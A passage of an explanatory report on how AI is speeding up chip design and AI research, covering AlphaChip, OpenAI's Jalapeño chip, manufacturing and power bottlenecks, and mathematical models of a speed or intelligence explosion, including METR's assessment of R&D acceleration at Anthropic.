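Scale also affects how an AI system should look for improvements. Agents usually test ideas on small models because each trial takes little compute. Muon came from a small contest and also worked in a much larger model, but a method that helps mainly at large scale could look useless in a small trial. Finding it would require larger and slower experiments, no matter how fast the agent writes code.

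## How AI can design better chips and obtain more of them

Once the software makes full use of a chip, a machine mind can only get faster with a better chip or more chips. AI now helps with most of chip design, but it does much less to speed up manufacturing, which depends on factories, suppliers and electricity.

### From idea to data centre

Engineers design a chip in increasing detail, starting with its architecture, which specifies the arithmetic units, the amount of memory, and how the parts connect. They then describe the circuits in a language such as SystemVerilog, and software translates this code into logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros. Verification checks that the logic does what it should. Layout gives every part a position on the silicon and connects the parts with wires. Sending the finished design to the factory is called tape-out.

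The factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers one layer at a time. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. The table gives rough times for an advanced AI chip. The first four stages overlap, so their times don't add up to the length of a project.

| Stage | Typical time | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–12 months | Proposes designs and tries them in software models |
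| Logic design | 6–12 months | Writes circuit code and makes existing circuits smaller or faster |
| Verification | 6–18 months | Writes tests and helps trace faults |
| Layout | 3–9 months | Positions large blocks and tunes the layout software |
| Tape-out and masks | 1–2 months | Helps calculate the mask patterns |
| Fabrication | 3–4 months | Helps spot defects and adjust the machines |
| Packaging and testing | 1–3 months | Helps inspect finished parts |
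| Installation | Weeks in a finished data centre, 1–3 years if someone has to build one | Writes much of the software the new chip needs |

Verification takes so long because nobody can test every case. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Engineers therefore combine selected tests with mathematical proofs that two versions of a circuit always give the same output. These proofs make small arithmetic circuits well suited to AI, because a program can check each proposed change and measure how much space or power it saves. AlphaEvolve made this kind of change when it simplified a circuit in Google's TPU.

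Mistakes are much harder to fix in hardware than in software. An agent that writes a faulty kernel can correct it and run it again within seconds. If a chip is made with a fault that verification missed, the company may need new masks and another few months in the factory.

### AlphaChip

Google has used AI for chip layout since about 2020. Its AlphaChip system does floorplanning, the part of layout that decides where the large blocks go. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the method as a kind of game. The system starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, then receives a score and adjusts its strategy. In the original research, the score was −(W + λC + γD), where W is the estimated wire length, C is how crowded the wiring is, D is how densely the parts are packed, and λ and γ set the weights of C and D.

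AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier chips before it lays out a new one. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that would take people weeks or months, and that these match or beat human layouts. Google used it for three successive generations of TPU and for its Axion processors, and the chip company MediaTek extended it for its own designs.

Other researchers have disputed how good the method is since Google's team described it in *Nature* in 2021. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method, partly from code that Google had released, and compared it with alternatives. Commercial layout software generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the ones that improve it. The group also found that Google's code used starting positions from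 a commercial tool, which the paper had not mentioned. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at the software company Synopsys, argued that the paper left out essential details and relied on weak comparisons.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum from Google's team. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led the work, and Google's Jeff Dean replied to the critics in November 2024. They said that Kahng's group had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested the method on outdated designs.

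The reply weakens the San Diego result as a test of AlphaChip at its best, because the method relies heavily on practice, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative given the same computing power. Settling that would require running rival methods on Google's own chip blocks, which outsiders can't do. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they are fit to manufacture and save engineers time, but weaker evidence that they are better than any other method could produce.

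### Jalapeño

AI was involved in more of the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs trained models but isn't meant for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this type. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge.

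The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a longer time of about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025 (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). That is still very fast. The two figures are compatible if OpenAI counted from around February 2025, when it already had a team.

Shilov (2026) noted in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the June announcement left unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI gave more detail in August, reporting in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI helped engineers explore possible designs, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues take the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices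 and a very good team. No second team built the same chip without AI, so nobody can separate these causes.

OpenAI published a technical report on the circuits in November. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, summarises its figures. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller and ran at the same speed. OpenAI estimates that AI's changes cut the logic area of the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, by 13% and that of the matrix unit by 10%. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported an OpenAI figure of 8% for the vector unit, perhaps because the two figures are based on different measures of area.

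These savings apply to parts of the chip. If the two units together filled 40% of its surface, for example, shrinking both by 10% would free 4% of the total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described a modest saving in time. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying the models improved components "that humans have already optimized" by finding changes that would have taken designers weeks.

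Jalapeño's overall gains are much larger. OpenAI reports that it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as leading Nvidia systems on three publicly available models. A single user of the model DeepSeek R1 received 700 tokens a second on Jalapeño, compared with 169 on the Nvidia system. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues point out that the tests used fairly short texts and that Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still beat the best public Rubin results on work per watt and roughly matched them on work per dollar.

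AI's circuit changes can explain only a small part of this. Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice the Blackwell figure used earlier. At that rate, reading 50 gigabytes of weights takes 3.2 milliseconds instead of 6.25, which on its own would raise a single chip's top speed from 160 to about 308 tokens a second. OpenAI bought this faster memory from a memory manufacturer. The architecture also cuts delays in moving data around the chip and between chips.

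AI may matter more in programming the chip. A new chip is of little use until someone writes kernels for it, which has long protected Nvidia because its customers already have software for its hardware. OpenAI says its models helped get three publicly available language models running well on Jalapeño within two months, though the chip's original production plan did not include them. For selected parts of one of these models, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

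### AMD and Synopsys

OpenAI has since worked on chips that other companies design. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a collaboration with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors. PPA stands for power, performance and area. According to 凤凰网, 14% was the best result on certain key blocks, not the improvement in the whole processor, so the headline overstates the gain. The blocks of AMD's next main CPU (its general-purpose processor) improved by less than 10%.

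The AMD result is still more informative than the Jalapeño one in one respect, because the models had to improve on blocks that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI says they achieved in under five months what normally takes about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions. A company risks a great deal of money when it sends a design for manufacture, so AMD's use of the changes is better evidence than a benchmark score.

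In October 2026, OpenAI also announced a partnership with Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes the plan for a specialised model that will operate this software itself. Human engineers spend much of their time running such tools, reading long reports about signals that arrive late or wires that don't fit, changing the design and running the tools again. An agent could do many rounds of this overnight, but each round would still take as long as the tools need, which can be hours or days for a large block.

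### What the start-ups claim

Several startups say AI can design a whole chip. All of them have something to sell, and most of their results come from simulation.

Architect Labs, which raised $24 million (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*), has published the most detail. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor that its AI agents designed from the architecture to the final layout. The company claims 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core.

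Frostbite uses an unusual model of computing called interaction nets, in which a program is a network of nodes and the processor runs it by rewriting connected pairs. These pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite many at once, in any order, without changing the result. Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must run in order is only 262. On average, about 12 rewrites can therefore run at a time, so extra hardware could make this program at most about 12 times faster.

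The agents began by reading research papers and testing ideas in simple software models. They produced a 141-page plan, but the team deleted it after the first circuit design showed that many of the plan's estimates were badly wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a model of the chip.

People chose the 25 test programs. The agents could use ten of them to tune the design, and the other 15 stayed hidden until the end. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) gives the two results separately:

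| Test programs | Performance per watt compared with the conventional core |
|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 kept hidden | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The overall figure matches a geometric mean, (6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25). The 3.83 is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs, though even that may be too high. Frostbite was compared with a simple core of the kind phones use for background tasks, which Architect Labs won't name. Some of the test programs handle a sixty-fourth of the usual amount of data, which may favour a processor that relies on small local memories. Nobody has made the chip, so its power consumption is an estimate. It also can't run existing software and isn't designed for language models.

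The company's other design is closer to what a language model would need. In August, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip that AI designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs real AI models, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. This tests whether the logic works but gives little indication of the speed and power use of a purpose-made version. According to TechSpot, an agent from the start-up Verkor.io also designed a processor in 12 hours, using an existing instruction set, RISC-V, for which software was already available.

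Ricursive Intelligence has the most direct connection to self-improvement. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded it in 2025 to automate chip design, with the stated aim of having AI design the chips that train better AI. In January 2026, before the company had a chip to test, investors valued it at $4 billion based on its founders' record and plans.

### What better design cannot shorten

A chip still needs many months of work after its design is finished, as OpenAI's Jalapeño shows. Shan and colleagues report that nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had spent only about three months testing the chips, because the other six went to making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips. By then, a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI expected only a limited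 number of Jalapeño systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027.

The whole project, from the first hiring to large-scale output, will thus take about 41 months, 25 of them after tape-out. If AI did all the design work instantly, the project would still take those 25 months, so it would finish only about 1.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the factory's work as the sequential part that limits the speedup.

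Overlapping projects can shorten the gap between new chips, though not the time each one takes to develop. In August, OpenAI was already well into its second generation and had started planning a third. With enough engineers or agents, a company could send a new design to the factory every few months. But each design would be sent before the previous chips came back, so it could not include lessons from them.

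Processing the wafers takes months because an advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, many of which can't start until an earlier one has finished. The factory deposits a thin film, prints a pattern, etches it, cleans the wafer, measures it and begins again. A factory can roughly halve the time for a few urgent wafers by giving them priority at every machine, but it can't do this for all its wafers because most of the time saved comes from moving ahead of other wafers.

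New chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The plant needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines and sold 44 of them in 2024. Their mirrors and lasers come from other specialised firms, which would also have to expand before ASML could make many more. An AI system could improve the design of such a machine, but the new version would still have to be built and tested.

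Electricity is the other constraint. Shan and colleagues say that power, rather than money or floor space, limits OpenAI's data centres. Connecting a large site to the grid often takes longer than building it or filling it with chips. Some companies install gas turbines on site to avoid the delay, as xAI has done for its Colossus 2 data centre.

Where power is scarce, a more efficient chip can partly substitute for more electricity. The work a data centre does per second is its power in watts multiplied by the work it does per joule. In OpenAI's tests with Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño processed about 18,200 input and output tokens a second per kilowatt of rated chip power, compared with 11,900 for the Nvidia system. At those rates, 100 megawatts of chips would process 1.8 billion tokens a second instead of 1.2 billion. The comparison leaves out the power used by cooling and other equipment. Present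 chips still use far more than the minimum energy that computing requires.

### Getting more chips

The world's stock of AI computing has grown mostly because companies keep buying more and better chips. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents and had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If new chips gave 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending would have to rise about 2.4-fold a year to account for the rest.

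Growth at this rate needs every part of the supply chain to expand together. The number of working AI chips that a year's production can add is the smallest of three quantities:

- W × d × y, where W is the number of wafers, d the number of chips on each, and y the share that work.
- M/m, where M is the available high-bandwidth memory and m is the amount each chip needs.
- P/p, where P is the new electrical power available and p is the power each chip needs, including cooling.

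Suppose a company buys 10,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each, and 70% of the chips work. That gives 420,000 chips. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts and the company has 500 megawatts to spare, it can run only 333,000 of them. An AI system that raised the share of working chips to 80% would add 60,000 chips that the company couldn't power. The system would help more by cutting the power each chip uses. In 2026, given the memory shortage, many buyers may be limited by memory rather than by chips or power.

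The quickest way for an AI system to get more hardware is to pay for it. Anyone with an account and a payment method can rent computing from a cloud company within minutes. For a leading AI company, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and OpenAI describes its strategy as a "flywheel" of this kind. But over a few months, factories can't make many more chips than they had planned, so extra spending mostly raises prices and shifts chips from one buyer to another. It increases the total supply only after manufacturers have had time to expand production.

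AI could use better planning to get more from existing factories and power lines. It could predict which machine is about to fail, find the cause of faulty chips sooner, or move computing jobs to places and times with spare electricity. Google's 0.7% gain from better scheduling shows that such savings can equal the capacity of thousands of machines, but also that a well-run system may have little left to improve. The gains may be larger in slow administrative work, such as preparing permit applications and co-ordinating suppliers, although AI would not make the officials and suppliers respond faster.

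Robots would help most where a shortage of workers causes the delay. Advanced chip factories already move wafers automatically, so there is more to gain in building factories, data centres and power stations. A robot that worked around the clock would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40. Suppose a data centre takes 24 months to build, and half of that time depends on how much labour is available. Robots working at human speed for 4.2 times the hours would cut that half to about 3 months, and the whole project to about 15. The other 12 months, spent on things like permits, transformer deliveries and a grid connection, would stay the same unless robots also sped up the factories that make the equipment.

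## The argument that faster minds would build ever faster computers

If AI systems design the chips they run on, each faster chip gives the next one faster designers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the supposed result a speed explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it into a few lines in a 1996 essay, "Staring at the Singularity". It has three premises:

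1. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research.
2. AI systems take over the research and do it as well as people.
3. These systems run on the new computers, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next two years' worth of work.

The first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 4, so computing speed would pass every finite level within four years.

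The argument depends heavily on how one reads its first premise, which is based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two calendar years. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reprints the start of the essay, where "every two years" becomes "every two years of work" and then "two subjective years". We can't tell from the historical record which version is right, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed.

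Using faster computers also doesn't make engineers think faster, which the speed explosion requires. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chip company Intel had to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall to its 1998 level.

Chalmers notes that a speed explosion doesn't require an increase in intelligence, though both could happen together. If each round doubled the designers' speed and made them 10% more intelligent, ten rounds would make them 1,024 times as fast and, on whatever scale one used, 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop the process eventually, but thinks it could still go far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky's essay predicted a singularity by 2021. It is now labeled "obsolete", and in later work he does not endorse its argument from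 hardware trends.

The series soon requires impossibly fast doublings. The fourth would have to take three months, about as long as a factory now needs just to process the wafers, and the tenth would have to take a day and a half.

### How much growth the argument needs

According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that much weaker growth in machine speed than a doubling each time would also produce a runaway.

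Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. The total is finite even though the percentage improvement shrinks each round, so that the 101st generation is only 2% faster than the 100th.

If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the sum 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. The first hundred rounds take about 10 years and the first million about 29, but there is no date by which infinitely many have finished. For the total time to be finite, speed has to grow slightly faster than n × log(n) × log(log(n)), continued through as many logarithms as one likes.

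### Why the length of each round matters

Many recent models of self-improvement use an equation from economics, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of AI capability. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

In one common version, A is the efficiency of AI software, so a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. The exponent r is then 1 + λ − β. Here λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model therefore predicts a singularity whenever λ is larger than β.

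Ord objects that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but a better AI system can't help build the next one until it is finished. He calls the time one round of this loop takes the generation time. Even the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker builds up in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone.

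Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum of all the T_n is finite.
- The sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on don't shrink fast enough, but they do if each denominator is raised to the power 1.01.

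Larger improvements can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord gives an example in which round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round it has 620 digits. These four rounds take about two years, yet A never becomes infinite. In another example, round n adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which leads to a singularity after about a century.

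The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an explosion would be. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and points out that even a tenfold speedup in AI research would bring a decade's progress every year. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the length of the rounds as something to measure.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

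If generation time has a floor and each round improves A by the same percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. In Ord's account, progress begins at the rate human researchers can sustain and speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a much higher but constant percentage rate, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, R is the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains fade if R is less than 1. If R is greater than 1, they grow from one development cycle to the next at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. For R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least ten months to double. More researchers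 or chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but they can raise the limit only by changing R or τ.

### The same series with a factory

Suppose the original two-year round consists of 1.5 years of thinking and half a year of manufacturing. The thinking time halves with each round, but manufacturing always takes half a year.

| Doubling | Years of thinking | Years in the factory | Years since the start | Years since the start in the original argument |
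|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| 3rd | 0.375 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5th | 0.09 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 10th | 0.003 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

After four years, when speed would become infinite under the original argument, the machines are only four times as fast as at the start. Ten doublings take about 8 years, compared with 20 at the human pace. By then each doubling takes six months, with about a day spent on thinking and the rest in the factory. Speed therefore grows fourfold each year, compared with 1.4-fold at the human pace.

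Half a year in the factory is optimistic. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip needed about nine months from the end of its design to the end of testing, which took three months, and large-scale output will probably take 25 months. If AI designers had to wait for large-scale output every time, each round would take at least 25 months, which is slower than Moore's law. They would more likely move to the first working chips, but only a limited number of their copies could do so.

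The designers could also work further ahead while they wait for the factory. After ten doublings, half a year of manufacturing would give them 512 years of their own time. If they used it to design chips several doublings better, each round would bring a larger jump and growth would be faster than exponential, though never infinite. In Ord's discrete model with a fixed generation time, growth is faster than exponential whenever A's gain per round grows more than in proportion to A. But the designers would have to predict how new materials and manufacturing steps behave before anyone had tried them, and they would lose a whole round if they made a mistake.

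### Three loops

Faster chips are only one way for AI to speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Estimated chance that progress would keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
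| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

Solomonoff's argument concerns the chip-technology loop. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because software research takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can themselves generate all the data needed to automate it. The other loops would then add to it. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. These estimates, which Forethought calls very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

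The estimates depend on how much improvement additional research produces. Let q be the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. If q is greater than 1, progress accelerates, because each doubling of output provides more than enough extra AI labour for the next. The time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/q − 1) each round. At q = 1 it stays the same, and at very large q it nearly halves each round, as in the original speed explosion.

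This calculation ignores the delays in the table. The loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest rounds, so they could take years to show much effect. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and the two chip loops later drive further progress at a more gradual pace.

### The rising cost of Moore's law

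Under the first premise of the speed explosion, every doubling is equally hard, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the density of transistors had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This slows the series, but the total time is still finite. If research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. AI researchers would have 15% more work to do each time but would do it twice as fast, so each round would take 57.5% as long as the last. The total time would be 2/(1 − 0.575), or about 4.7 years instead of 4.

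Forethought's figures lead to the same answer. Forethought estimates from historical data that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Each doubling of computing per dollar has therefore needed about 15% more total research (a factor of 2^(1/5)). Forethought expects a smaller return on thinking alone, since the other inputs would not grow with it, and it expects returns to fall as chips approach physical limits. The series would fail only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last.

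The extra research matters even less in the version with a factory, where ten doublings take about 8.5 years instead of 8, because manufacturing takes up most of the time.

A more serious problem is that denser or cheaper chips don't necessarily make one mind think faster. Over three generations of Nvidia hardware, the calculated top speed of a large language model rose by only about 20% per generation. If each round makes the designers 20% faster and needs no more research than the last, the series adds up to 12 years. If each round needs 15% more research than the last, it is only about 4% shorter, and the total rises to 48 years.

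Designers can partly compensate by running more copies of themselves. Chalmers mentions that Solomonoff also discussed a rapidly growing population of AI researchers. But copies help only with work that can be divided, and some will duplicate each other's ideas. Better chips also require more money for equipment, which faster thinking doesn't directly provide.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

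The software loop does not require making new chips, but AI researchers still need computers to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may eventually spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question as a single number, σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. A high σ means that labour can largely replace computing. A σ below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. In their model, effective research effort is

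F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing for research, L is research labour and γ is the weight given to computing. At σ = 1, this becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it.

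Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1 and the amount of computing is fixed, software progress can explode only if each improvement makes further percentage gains easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the returns to research labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

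To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have responded by buying much more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this in two ways:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
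|---|---|---|
| Computing of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace computing fairly easily |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Extra labour is almost useless without more experiments |

The results differ because the largest AI models grew quickly. Although each unit of computing became cheaper, an experiment on the scale of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of σ is negative, which the economic model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

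Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run each year, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate uses better data, but taking account of the computing used for training changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the estimate described research correctly.

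### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Whitfill and Wu cite a summary of this debate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. One reply to the objection is that better researchers get more from the same chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand experiments with the computation needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu's calculation assumes that this advantage stays constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, a fixed number of chips would limit them less. The reply is weaker for improvements that help much more at large scale, as the move to transformers did.

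Davidson also argues from the returns to research labour. According to Forethought, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimate that doubling the thinking that goes into software produces about 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate narrowly favours acceleration, since at 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and the explosion ends almost at once.

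Finally, a shortage of computing power need not be permanent. In a Forethought paper, Davidson and two colleagues argue that even if the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion, the chip loops still could, because more and better chips would allow more experiments. This answers the claim that a bottleneck would prevent an explosion altogether, but they accept that AI progress might have to wait for factories to make the chips.

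### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence about a real feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

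The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

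METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

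If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from better software and more computing. If both had contributed equally and computing grew no faster than before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

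Cotra then assumes that σ = 1 and that labour and computing for experiments matter equally. This makes research output proportional to the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times as much labour is needed. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. The estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

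The estimate is very uncertain, but it bears on Whitfill and Wu's question. If AI assistance did double the pace, then probably either extra labour is useful without more experiments, or AI also made experiments cheaper or more informative. Either possibility counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck objection, at least at today's speeds.

Outsiders can't check METR's central judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders also can't check METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating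 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The assessment also doesn't establish that AI can improve itself without people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported early signs that this might change soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

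A doubled pace of research does not show that a runaway has begun, either. AI assistance might double the speed of research and hold it there, or each improvement might make the next one come sooner. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, caution that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. Burtsev's model also allows progress to be rapid without being self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying process to start too slowly for anyone to notice.

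Ord argues that progress over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, capability would never become infinite, even though the growth might look like the approach to a singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. If training a new model still takes about three months, as Forethought estimated in 2025, and each run has to wait for the last, improvements that require a new model can complete at most four cycles a year.

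## Physical limits on speed and memory

Physical limits would end any speed explosion, so it matters how far away they are. The nearest come from present chip technology and the furthest from quantum mechanics.

### Heat, wires and leakage

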